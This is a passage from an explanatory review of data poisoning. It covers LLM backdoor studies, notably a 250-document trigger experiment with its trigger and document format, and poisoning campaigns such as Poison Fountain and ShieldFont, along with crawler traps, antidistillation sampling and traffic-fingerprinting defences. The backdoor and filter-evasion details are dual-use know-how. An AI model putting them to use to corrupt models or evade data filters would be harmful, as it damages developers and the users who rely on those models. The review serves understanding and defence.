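Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the corrupted share. But the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers and varied with model size and training length. They suggest that rare but informative examples cause this. In a simplified model they could solve exactly, one plausible mix of common and rare examples gives an exponent of 1.5 when there are far more examples than features, but about 0.67 when the two grow in proportion. A figure from one training run may therefore be a poor guide to another. They note that they had to corrupt a larger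 share of the text than researchers who study backdoors do.

### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

Until recently, researchers usually expressed the size of a backdoor attack as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch.

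The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained each combination three times.

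Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably garbled.

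The increase was above 200 for every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the backdoor failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the usual training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The effect was about the same across model sizes, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest models.

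This is probably because ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger. Adding clean documents doesn't weaken the link between the trigger and gibberish if none of them contain the trigger followed by anything else. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may make up for any dilution.

How the poisoned examples are spread across training batches matters a little. In another experiment, the researchers trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. It needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suggest this is because a model has to adjust its parameters in response to the poison a certain number of times, and all the examples in one batch contribute to a single adjustment.

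In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

### What the 250 documents did not do

Souly and colleagues designed their backdoors to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, so their results don't mean that 250 documents can make a language model worse in general. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the poison changed scores on eight standard tests by at most one percentage point, and someone who never typed the trigger would notice no difference.

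Damaging a model's general performance would take much more poisoned data. One per cent of the largest model's training text is 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents as long as the poisoned ones. The 250-document result therefore only weakly supports projects such as Poison Fountain, which aims to damage language models by feeding them corrupted text.

A backdoor also does little to protect a person's privacy. The model still learns whatever the rest of its training data contains about them, and it can use that information whenever the trigger is absent.

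Later training may remove the backdoor too. Companies usually train a language model further to make it helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues imitated this by training their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The test favoured the operator, because the training directly contradicted the backdoor's behaviour. Souly and colleagues mention earlier work in which a gibberish backdoor survived more realistic training, and consider the question open.

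They also left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that it does. In a single training run, 2,500 documents meant to make a model take a harmful action worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts containing the trigger.

### How a group can teach a classifier a pattern

People who supply data to a company can also plant a pattern openly, for their own benefit. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group needs to be to succeed. For example, freelancers on a job platform might all add the same unusual symbol to their résumés and list a certain skill. If the platform's classifier learns to connect the two, it will credit anyone who uses the symbol with that skill.

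Hardt and colleagues proved a minimum success rate for this strategy:

$$S(\alpha)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\kappa)\Delta+\kappa}{1-2\kappa}\cdot\xi.$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $S(\alpha)$ is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen person the target label once that person adds the symbol.
- $\alpha$ is the group's share of the people in the training data.
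- $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) is the share of unaltered records that already contain the symbol.
- $\Delta$ is the largest lead in probability that another label has over the target label among those unaltered records. It is at most 1.
- $\kappa$ (kappa) is the largest error in the classifier's estimates of the label probabilities. It is zero for the best possible classifier.

Suppose 500 of the 100,000 people on a platform join the group, so $\alpha$ is 0.005. The symbol appears in one unaltered résumé in 5,000, which makes $\xi$ equal to 0.0002. If $\Delta$ is 0.6 and $\kappa$ is 0.1, the middle factor is $(0.9\times0.6+0.1)/0.8=0.8$. The guaranteed success rate is then

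$$1-\frac{0.995}{0.005}\times0.8\times0.0002\approx0.968,$$

or 96.8 per cent. If the symbol instead appeared in one unaltered résumé in 100, the result would be below zero, so the formula would guarantee nothing. The group might still succeed, because the formula gives only a minimum.

### When the number matters and when the share does

*Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a simpler version of the formula without the middle factor:

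$$S(\alpha)\ge 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi.$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by the total number of records makes it easier to interpret. The top times $\xi$ is then the number of unaltered records that contain the symbol, and the bottom is the number of altered records. In the example, about 20 résumés contain the symbol by chance and 500 had it added on purpose, so the guarantee is $1-20/500$, or 96 per cent. The total size of the training set matters only if it changes one of these two numbers.

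The difference between inventing a trigger and changing the meaning of an ordinary word may explain why some researchers find that poisoning takes a fixed number of examples and others that it takes a fixed share. A larger training set contains hardly any more examples of a made-up trigger, so the number of poisoned documents can stay the same. But it contains more ordinary pictures of dogs, so changing what "dog" means takes more altered pictures to compete with them. This fits the Nightshade tests, in which a model trained on more clean pictures also took more altered ones to mislead.

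However, the formula can't be the whole explanation. It implies that a single altered record is guaranteed to succeed if no unaltered record contains the symbol, yet 100 documents weren't enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The formula assumes that the company already knows exactly how common each kind of record is, but a real network has to learn this from examples.

Hardt and colleagues also considered a group that wants a classifier to ignore some information, such as a person's age. Members leave their records unchanged except for the label, which they replace with the one that would be most likely if nobody knew their age. With the best possible classifier, the guarantee is

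$$S(\alpha)\ge 1-\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ (tau) measures how much age normally changes the probabilities of the labels. If age changes them by one percentage point on average, a sixth of the population is enough to guarantee that the classifier ignores age 90 per cent of the time. If it changes them by five points, the same guarantee requires half the population. Hiding a pattern that is present in everyone's data can therefore take a much larger group than planting a new one.

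### Tests on résumés and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 for training and the rest for testing. The task for a small language model was to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills. The researchers inserted a rarely used dash after every 20 words of some training résumés and trained the model more than 2,000 times under different conditions.

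When they could also change the labels, the strategy worked consistently with fewer than 125 altered résumés, or 0.5 per cent of the training data. The model learned to predict the target skill whenever the dash appeared.

Because members of a real group may not be able to choose their labels, Hardt and colleagues also tested a version that added the dash only to résumés that already had the target label. Changing about 10 per cent of those résumés was enough to make the model include the target skill among its predictions, but the strategy didn't reliably make it the top prediction. The changed résumés made up about 1 per cent of the whole set for database administrators, 2 per cent for web developers and 5 per cent for software developers.

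The top prediction became easier to control when the researchers randomised some of the other labels, because this weakened the ordinary connections between words and skills that competed with the dash. Longer training also helped the group, because a better-trained model responded to the dash more reliably. Spacing the dashes 10 or 50 words apart made little difference.

In these tests, the company did nothing to stop the group. A platform that removed unusual symbols before training would probably defeat this version of the strategy with very little effort. Members could use a subtler signal, such as a particular phrase, but more unaltered résumés might then contain it by accident.

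Other calculations suggest that some groups would have to be much larger. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives guarantees for a limited number of records, where chance also affects the result. Whatever form a signal takes, it is easier to plant if the target label is already common among records that contain it. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) describes a test of this kind of guarantee in which a single group had no guaranteed success until it supplied about 6 per cent of the data. The guarantee reached its maximum at about 16 per cent. In a set of 500,000 records, with one record per person, 6 per cent is 30,000 people. A smaller group might still succeed, because these figures are theoretical guarantees rather than results from training a model.

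Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner studied music fans who reorder their playlists to make a streaming service recommend an underrepresented artist. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), one altered playlist has little effect, but enough fans acting together can increase the artist's visibility. The fans can get the information they need to plan this from public web pages. Because they might really listen to the altered playlists, the service may find it harder to justify discarding them than a résumé full of stray dashes. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner left building an app to organise the fans for future work.

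### Why people might not join

A group that is large enough to succeed still has to persuade people to take part. Hardt and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. Suppose a member gains $S$ from the group's success and pays a cost $c$ for joining, while an outsider gets a fraction $\gamma$ (gamma) of the same gain for nothing. Joining makes sense only if

$$S-c>\gamma S,\qquad\text{or}\qquad S>\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

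If the burden of joining is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once the success rate is above 40 per cent, and the group can then grow without further encouragement. But if outsiders get 90 per cent of the benefit, the rate would have to be above 200 per cent, which is impossible. A symbol that works for anyone who copies it could easily have this problem, unless members kept it secret or joined for reasons other than their own gain.

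### Several groups at once

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes how two groups with different aims can undermine each other on the same platform. *Sync or Sink* (2025) gives bounds for several groups whose coordination is imperfect.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the guarantee to any number of groups. For the best possible classifier, the minimum success rate of group $c$ is

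$$S_c\ge 1-\xi_c\,\Delta_c\,\frac{1-\bar\alpha}{\alpha_c}-\xi\,\frac{\bar\alpha-\alpha_c-\beta_c}{\alpha_c}.$$

The first subtracted term is the competition from unaltered records, as before, where $\bar\alpha$ is the combined share of all the groups. The second is the competition from other groups, which depends on $\xi$, the largest share of any other group's altered records that contain group $c$'s symbol, and on $\beta_c$, the combined share of the other groups that want the same label.

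Suppose 500 of the platform's 100,000 people form a second group that wants a different label. If the second group's altered résumés never contain the first group's symbol, the first group's guarantee is 97.6 per cent. If a tenth of them contain it, the guarantee falls to 87.6 per cent. If both groups choose the same symbol but want different labels, neither has any guarantee. If they also want the same label, the overlap no longer lowers the guarantee and the groups help each other.

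Battiloro and colleagues give the example of neighbourhood associations trying to influence a city's software for planning climate measures. One might want more trees and another better drainage. They could agree on separate signals in advance, but only if they know about each other. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts would occur.

### Why rare data gives people more influence

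One person among 100,000 has almost no influence on a classifier's general rules. Even with the rare symbol from the earlier example, a single altered résumé would be outnumbered by about 20 that contain the symbol by chance. A well-organised group of 500 could probably make the classifier respond to that symbol, but the group makes up only 0.5 per cent of the data, well below the 4.76 per cent at which Kearns and Li's limit rules out a guarantee of at most 5 per cent error.

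People may need far fewer altered records to change what a model learns about something rare, such as a little-known person's name, than about something common, such as a celebrity's. Suppose a woman's name appears on 40 ordinary web pages, and she and her friends publish 400 altered pages that link it to the wrong profession. By the simpler formula, a classifier trained on all these pages would learn the wrong profession with a probability of at least $1-40/400$, or 90 per cent. If 40,000 ordinary pages mentioned her, the formula would give no guarantee for the same 400 altered pages.

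The calculation assumes that the company gives every page equal weight, but the company might remove near-duplicates or trust a newspaper more than a new personal website. Altered data can also be easier to find when its subject or pattern is rare. A company that notices 400 new pages about an obscure person, or a strange dash in 500 résumés, can leave out those pages or résumés.

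## Can website owners spoil the text that language models learn from?

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that download web pages in bulk, to stay away from some or all of their pages. Crawlers are supposed to check this file first, but nothing enforces the requests in it. A large study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), found that crawlers follow only some of them. Some owners have therefore begun to give crawlers false or meaningless text.

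### From a crawler's visit to a training set

According to Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025), Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, received more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers, nearly 1 per cent of its total. Business Standard's *Can text-native web fonts protect websites from AI companies scraping data?* cites reports that AI companies' bots made up as much as 97 per cent of the traffic at some open-source software projects. Some of the crawlers gave false identities and used home internet addresses, which makes them hard to block.

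Corrupted text can enter a training set only if a crawler downloads and stores it, as *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) points out. A developer can stop it at this stage by blocking known sources or limiting how many pages the crawler takes from one site.

The developer then extracts the main text from the HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. Extraction programs drop menus and advertisements, and some drop text that the page hides from human visitors. Those programs would remove a false paragraph in invisible type, but not a visible one in the middle of an article.

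Next, the developer removes duplicates, often by checking how many short runs of words two documents share. If 1,000 websites post the same false page, this step may leave only one copy. Text that a program newly generates for each visit gets through more easily.

Quality filters come next. Simple rules can discard pages that are very repetitive or have hardly any full sentences, and a small model may score the rest. These filters usually remove random words, but a well-written false statement can pass because they mostly check how a text is written, not whether it is true.

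Filters can work with little computing power. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes one that keeps dangerous knowledge out of a language model. It approved about 90 per cent of documents after a simple search for blocked terms, and sent the rest, which contained two or more of those terms, to a small classifier. A developer could train a similar classifier to find corrupted text.

Finally, the developer mixes the web pages with other sources, such as books and code. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the result often contains trillions of tokens. A website with 1,000 false pages of 1,000 tokens each would supply one ten-millionth of a training set of ten trillion tokens. The false pages remain in the data but have very little influence on what the model learns in general. However, about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

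### Poison Fountain's faulty code

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, supplies corrupted text for other people's websites. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that website owners hide links to it in their pages, and crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of faulty computer code. The code contains logic errors, which let a program run but make its result wrong. For example, a payroll program might always leave out the last employee.

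The project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says the people behind the project want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One of them told The Register, a technology news site, that they work for major US AI companies, and argued that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) says the group has five members and was inspired by research from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. That research, the 250-document study, tested only backdoors.

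Faulty code is well suited to getting past a filter, because it looks much like working code and each sample can be different. But developers can run code and check the result, which they can't do with an essay. Ordinary public code also contains plenty of bugs, so models already learn from some faulty examples. Developers can also download samples from Poison Fountain to build a filter, without logging in.

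Blocking the project's own address might not be enough, because Miasma, a separate program that traps crawlers, can pass on Poison Fountain's text through the address of any website that runs it. The amount of text needed is a bigger obstacle. To make up 1 per cent of a ten-trillion-token training set, 100 billion tokens of faulty code would have to survive every stage.

### A font that shows readers different words

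ShieldFont, a free web font released in July 2026, puts the false words in the article itself. The design studio Seneda & Abrucio made it with the Danish type foundry Playtype. It relies on people reading the page on their screens, while most large-scale scrapers read only the HTML.

Fonts can replace one set of characters with another on the screen. Many use this to join an "f" and an "i" into a single, neater shape. ShieldFont uses it to replace whole words. In an example from SoylentNews' *Open source project fools AI scrapers with poisoned font*, the HTML contains "daughter", but the font displays "journalist", the word the writer intended.

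The program replaces about a quarter of the words. It chooses each false word from one of roughly 250 groups, sorted by grammar and type of meaning, so one plural abstract noun replaces another. The sentence stays grammatical, which should help it pass a quality filter.

In the studio's own tests, 55.8 per cent of passages altered by ShieldFont no longer made the original factual claim. According to TechSpot, the studio also ran passages through FineWeb-Edu, a filter used to build a large public training set. Only about one in ten of the passages that had passed before the change still passed. Out of 1,000 such passages, around 100 would get through, and perhaps 56 of those would no longer make the original claim. The real number could be lower, since the passages that pass may be the ones that changed least. ShieldFont therefore seems better at keeping text out of training sets than at corrupting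 a model. Its designers count both as success, because a rejected article doesn't train a model.

The designers also say that the font is "not unbreakable", according to Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*. A scraper can take a picture of the page and use text recognition to get the words that people see. According to Hackaday's *ShieldFont* (2026), this extra work should make scraping significantly more expensive.

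Scrapers can also download the font and reverse its substitutions, which takes less work. ShieldFont comes with three public word lists, and website owners can make private ones, but these can't stay secret because every visitor's browser needs them to display the page. The designers argue that scrapers don't know in advance which sites use the font. That uncertainty protects a site only until someone checks for the font, which should be easy to recognise because it replaces thousands of whole words.

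Search engines also read the HTML, so they may list an article under the wrong words and not show it to people searching for the right ones. Anyone who copies and pastes a sentence gets the false version, and so does a translation program.

Blind readers face a worse problem, because the screen readers that read pages aloud to them work from the same code. According to Qazinform's *A new font was created to protect online writing from AI*, ShieldFont hides the altered text from screen readers by default so that they don't read out false words. An experimental feature supplies the real text instead, but slowly. Neither option helps people who can see the page but replace its font with one they find easier to read. One Hackaday reader with poor eyesight complained of seeing the false words with no explanation.

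Hackaday suggests using the font only for archived pages or pages that the owner doesn't want search engines to list anyway. That would avoid the search problem but not the others. The idea has still spread. *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots* (Foley, 2026) describes Sans AI, a font that looks like Courier on screen but turns into nonsense when someone scrapes it.

### Trapping crawlers in endless pages

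Other programs are mainly meant to waste a crawler's time. Nepenthes, by a pseudonymous programmer, generates pages whose links lead only to more generated pages, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. It sends each page slowly and fills it with text from a Markov generator, which picks each word based on what usually follows the words before it. A few words in a row look normal, but the page as a whole makes no sense.

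Iocaine, by the developer Gergely Nagy, sits between a website and its visitors and sends similar nonsense to suspected crawlers. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth does something comparable for customers who turn it on. It adds links that people can't see, marked with an instruction not to follow them. A visitor that follows several is probably a bot ignoring the instruction, so the links also help Cloudflare identify crawlers. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers*, Cloudflare prefers this to blocking because a blocked crawler's owner notices and changes tactics.

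A trap can waste a crawler's resources even if the developer later deletes every page, but it can corrupt a model only if the pages are kept for training. These aims can conflict. A trap that takes ten seconds to send each page ties up a connection for longer, but it delivers at most 8,640 pages a day over that connection. Markov text is also a poor choice for corruption because a filter can easily recognise it. Cloudflare doesn't aim to corrupt models, and it fills its maze with real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, although the report quoted by Schneier on Security said it was unproven whether this precaution works.

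Traps seem to change how crawlers behave on individual sites. Nagy reported that Iocaine eliminated 94 per cent of the bot traffic to his site, according to *Digital Resistance*, which also says that only OpenAI's crawler had escaped such traps. These are reports from the people who run the traps, and less traffic on one site doesn't show much harm to a crawler's owner. A crawler can wait for a slow page while it downloads thousands of others. *Anti-AI in the Wild* notes that the supply of new addresses may never run out, so a crawler stops only when it reaches its own limits. A developer can defeat the trap by setting a low limit for unfamiliar sites.

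The traps also have drawbacks for their owners. The United Nations University (UNU) warns that they strain the server and use energy, perhaps more than the benefits justify. OSnews points out that Nepenthes also catches almost any crawler that enters, including search engine crawlers that the owner might welcome.

### How a company can make its own answers harder to copy

AI companies have a similar problem with one another. A rival can send a language model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The copied model is called the teacher and the new one the student. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful to the student because they show how to reach an answer. Here the teacher's owner is the protector, and the rival is the operator.

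Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to choose the teacher's words so that a student learns less from them. The owner can't inspect the rival's model, so it uses a surrogate student. It also makes a second copy of the surrogate and shifts the copy's values slightly in the direction that makes it worse at, for example, mathematics. Each possible next word $w$ then gets a score:

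$$\hat\Delta(w)=\frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(w)-\log p_{\text{surrogate}}(w)}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that each version gives the word, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the shift. The score is high for words that the worse copy favours. Training a student on such words should move it towards the worse copy. The teacher then picks words with probabilities proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\text{teacher}}(w)+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(w)\Big),$$

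where $\tau$ (the temperature) sets how random the choice is and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection.

For example, a teacher with a temperature of 1 might give "so" a probability of 60 per cent and "thus" 40 per cent. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is zero for "so" and $\ln 3$ for "thus", the weight of "thus" triples from 0.4 to 1.2, while "so" stays at 0.6. The teacher now writes "thus" two times out of three. Either word would do, but these small changes add up over a long answer.

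Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, using a student whose design differed from the surrogate's. When the teacher still got 70 per cent of the problems right, the student did worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's answers. Making the teacher's word choices more random had this effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

The protection still makes the answers worse. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) estimate that a 20 per cent drop in the teacher's accuracy buys roughly a 40 per cent loss for the student. Even correct answers can look strange. In one sample from a setting with about 71 per cent accuracy, the teacher's reasoning about a painter's sales began with stray words such as "fiber" and a refusal to help with sales calculations, but it then solved the problem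 correctly.

### Later tests of antidistillation sampling

Libon and colleagues repeated the original test with a rival who tries to get around the alterations. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these made the answers useful for training again at every setting that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70 per cent or more. They then let the rival ask again when an answer was wrong. With an average of two requests per question, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of the five settings tested. The owner can't easily forbid repeat requests, because honest customers who get a wrong answer also have to ask again.

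Some services let customers write the beginning of the model's answer. When Libon and colleagues started every answer with the word "First", the student's accuracy rose by about five more percentage points. With enough requests, it recovered almost completely at all five settings.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a rival trains a student on protected answers and then continues with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers to a problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. At settings that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10 and 30 per cent, the students ended up almost as good as one that had learned from unprotected answers. They were also better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the protected answers still helped the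 rival. The damage lasted only at a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 86 per cent, which would make the teacher useless to customers. The student was very small, with half a billion parameters, but this test is fairer than the original one because serious competitors do use reinforcement learning.

Companies more commonly hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary. Javaheri and colleagues used a weak model to expand summaries back into full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on the expanded versions improved about as much as those trained on the originals. Libon and colleagues also mention a case closer to deliberate corruption. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the company's service silently adds descriptions of fake tools to some sessions.

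### What AI developers have disclosed

Developers have said much less about corrupted web pages. OpenAI, the only AI company to reply to Ars Technica for *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, said it was aware of efforts to disrupt AI crawlers and confirmed it was working on a way to counter the traps. *Anti-AI in the Wild* points out that operators of commercial crawlers don't publish what they download or keep. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Poison Fountain's code or ShieldFont's altered text has reached a training set, or how much the filters removed.

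Nobody has publicly traced a decline in a released model to any of these campaigns. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an article on AI poisoning, also concludes that their wider effectiveness can't be proved.

People have made chatbots repeat false statements, but probably without affecting their training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who published an invented ranking of the best hot-dog-eating reporters, with himself first. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. Training a new model takes far longer, so they must have found the article through a live web search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and links such groups to a false report of Donald Trump's death from rabies in DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. That error also seems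 to have come from search results, and such errors can disappear once the false page is removed, without any change to the model.

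## Does noise work better when it is renewed at every use?

Someone who publishes a cloaked photo can't change the copies an operator has already made. But a browser can add different dummy data to every connection, and a website can show each visitor a new puzzle. An operator who has learned to remove earlier noise may then have to start over.

This advantage disappears if the operator keeps recordings. Like a published photo, a recorded connection can't be changed, so the operator can analyze it later with a better method. How much this matters depends on how long the data stays sensitive. The answer to a login puzzle is useless after a minute, but a record that someone visited a clinic's website could harm that person decades later.

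Fresh noise can even do harm when it hides the same secret each time, because each use gives another clue to the secret. This happens when a survey respondent spins again for every interview, or when someone visits the same website every morning with new noise each time. The operator has to guess that all the visits went to the same place, but people's habits often make that easy.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

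Encryption hides what a web page contains but not how much data arrives or when. A newspaper's front page might load 80 pictures in quick succession, while a page of plain text arrives in one short burst. An eavesdropper can use such differences to work out which site someone is visiting, a method called website fingerprinting.

Researchers mostly test it on Tor, a free network that encrypts traffic and passes it through several relays to hide who is visiting which sites. An internet provider can see that a customer is using Tor, but not which sites the customer opens. To find out, the provider visits a list of sites through Tor, records the packets from each visit and trains a classifier on the recordings, then runs the classifier on the customer's traffic.

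Tor sends all data in units of 512 bytes, so packet size reveals nothing. An early method that relied on packet sizes identified only 3 per cent of visits to 775 sites. But the order of the packets differs between sites. In *Deep Fingerprinting*, Sirinam and Juarez (2018) trained a neural network on only the direction of each packet, to or from the user. They used about 1,000 recorded visits to each of 95 sites, and the network identified the right site 98.3 per cent of the time.

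They then tested four defences, each time training the network on traffic that carried the same defence.

| Defence | How it disguises traffic | Extra data | Extra loading time | Sites identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| WTF-PAD | Fills quiet moments with dummy packets | 64% | 0% | 90.7% |
| Walkie-Talkie | Makes pairs of sites look alike | 31% | 34% | 49.7% |
| BuFLO | Sends packets at a constant rate | 246% | 137% | 12.6% |
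| Tamaraw | Sends at a constant rate and pads sites to similar totals | 328% | 242% | 11.8% |

In earlier tests, attacks on WTF-PAD and Walkie-Talkie had been less than 30 per cent accurate, and Tor's developers had shown interest in the kind of padding WTF-PAD uses. Anyone who relied on WTF-PAD before 2018 would have been exposed if an eavesdropper had kept recordings of their traffic and had sample visits from about the same time, because websites change.

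BuFLO and Tamaraw remained effective, but they make pages take more than twice as long to load, which few people would accept. In 2026 Deepashree Kedia of Stanford University repeated the experiment and identified 31.7 per cent of sites despite BuFLO and 26.1 per cent despite Tamaraw, so both defences may protect less than the first test suggested.

### Why a random decoy can be worse than a fixed one

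Walkie-Talkie comes closest to making the classifier's answer uninformative. It pairs a sensitive site with an ordinary one and adds packets and delays until visits to either produce the same pattern. When Sirinam and Juarez counted the classifier's top two predictions instead of only the first, the correct site was among them 98.44 per cent of the time. The classifier had evidently identified the pair but could only guess which of the two sites the user had opened.

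This works only if each site in a pair serves as the other's decoy. Storing all the pairs takes space, so a simpler program might pick a random decoy for every visit. The network identified 87.2 per cent of sites when decoys were picked this way.

Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose half of all visits go to a clinic and half to a shop. If both always produce the same combined pattern, seeing that pattern leaves the odds at one to one. But if visits to the clinic produce it ten times as often as visits to the shop, the odds become ten to one in favour of the clinic. The user's protection comes from another site producing the same pattern just as often, not from the variety that a new decoy adds at every visit.

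### How much of this works outside the laboratory?

In these tests, the user visited only sites that the eavesdropper had trained on. Sirinam and Juarez also ran a harder test that included 20,000 visits to other sites. On undefended traffic, their network flagged 95.7 per cent of visits to the sites on the eavesdropper's list and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the others.

Those rates come from a test in which about a third of the visits went to listed sites. If only one visit in 1,000 did, then out of 100,000 visits the network would correctly flag about 96 and wrongly flag about 700, so only about one flag in eight would be right. That could be enough to choose whom to watch more closely, but not to prove that a particular visit went to a listed site.

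Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, note that recent website fingerprinting methods exceed 90 per cent accuracy in controlled experiments, but that most studies test them in only one scenario. Researchers still disagree about how dangerous these methods are in practice. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, attribute this disagreement to laboratory settings that leave out changing network conditions, background noise and the full range of sites people visit.

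### A new defence for every connection

Mullvad, which sells a virtual private network (VPN), built an optional defence that changes with each connection. A VPN encrypts a customer's traffic and sends it through the company's server. The defence, called DAITA (Defense Against AI-guided Traffic Analysis), makes all packets the same size and adds dummy ones.

The first version of Mullvad's DAITA used the same rules for every customer's dummy packets, which made it easier for a determined eavesdropper to design an attack around them. According to Mullvad's *DAITA version 2 now available on all platforms*, the server now picks one of thousands of configurations at random whenever a device connects. Two people who open the same page should therefore produce different traffic. Mullvad says version 2 also sends about half as many dummy packets, with the same level of protection.

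Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026), in *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*, describe the method behind it. Each defence consists of small programs that move between a few states at random. In a given state, a program might wait 20 milliseconds and send a dummy packet, or briefly hold back real packets. The researchers generate such programs at random, test them in a simulator on a few recorded visits, and keep those that add no more data and delay than set limits allow. They want a great many acceptable defences, so they don't search for the best one. Choosing up to five programs for each end of the connection from a stock of 1,000 gives about $7\times10^{25}$ combinations.

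An eavesdropper therefore can't train on the exact defence a user will have, but it can generate thousands of others in the same way. To test the effect, Pulls and colleagues trained five kinds of attack twice, first with the normal amount of training. The second time, they gave each recorded visit a newly generated defence every time the training program used that visit, and trained each attack until it stopped improving. The table shows the best result from any of the five attacks on visits to 95 sites, in a simulation without network congestion.

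| Defence | Extra data | Extra time | Sites identified, normal training | Sites identified, long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| FRONT (random dummy packets) | 73% | 0% | 90.8% | 96.3% |
| New defence each time, dummy packets only | 59% | 0% | 75.2% | 93.5% |
| RegulaTor (regular sending pattern) | 90% | 8% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| New defence each time, with delays | 98% | 68% | 26.0% | 78.3% |
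| Tamaraw | 129% | 73% | 32.5% | 44.8% |

Changing the defence at each use helped a lot against an eavesdropper that had not trained on such defences. The strongest type of attack identified about 2 per cent of sites through the new dummy-packet defences when trained only on unprotected traffic, but 93.5 per cent after long training on defences of the same kind. All the training for the long experiment took 27 days on a mix of graphics cards, and an internet provider or a government could easily afford that much computing.

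Dummy packets alone give weak protection because they leave every real packet in place. With enough examples, a classifier can learn to pick out the real sequence, whatever rule generated the dummy packets. Delays move the real packets, which destroys some of the information, but they don't guarantee safety. Jollès, Wicky and colleagues (2026) found in *Website fingerprinting on Nym* that a network that adds both delays and dummy traffic still leaves features that identify websites.

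Mullvad's description of version 2 mentions dummy packets and equal packet sizes but no delays, so the dummy-packet row probably better reflects what its customers get. The company plans to add a new type of defence in version 3.

### Two connections with opposite results

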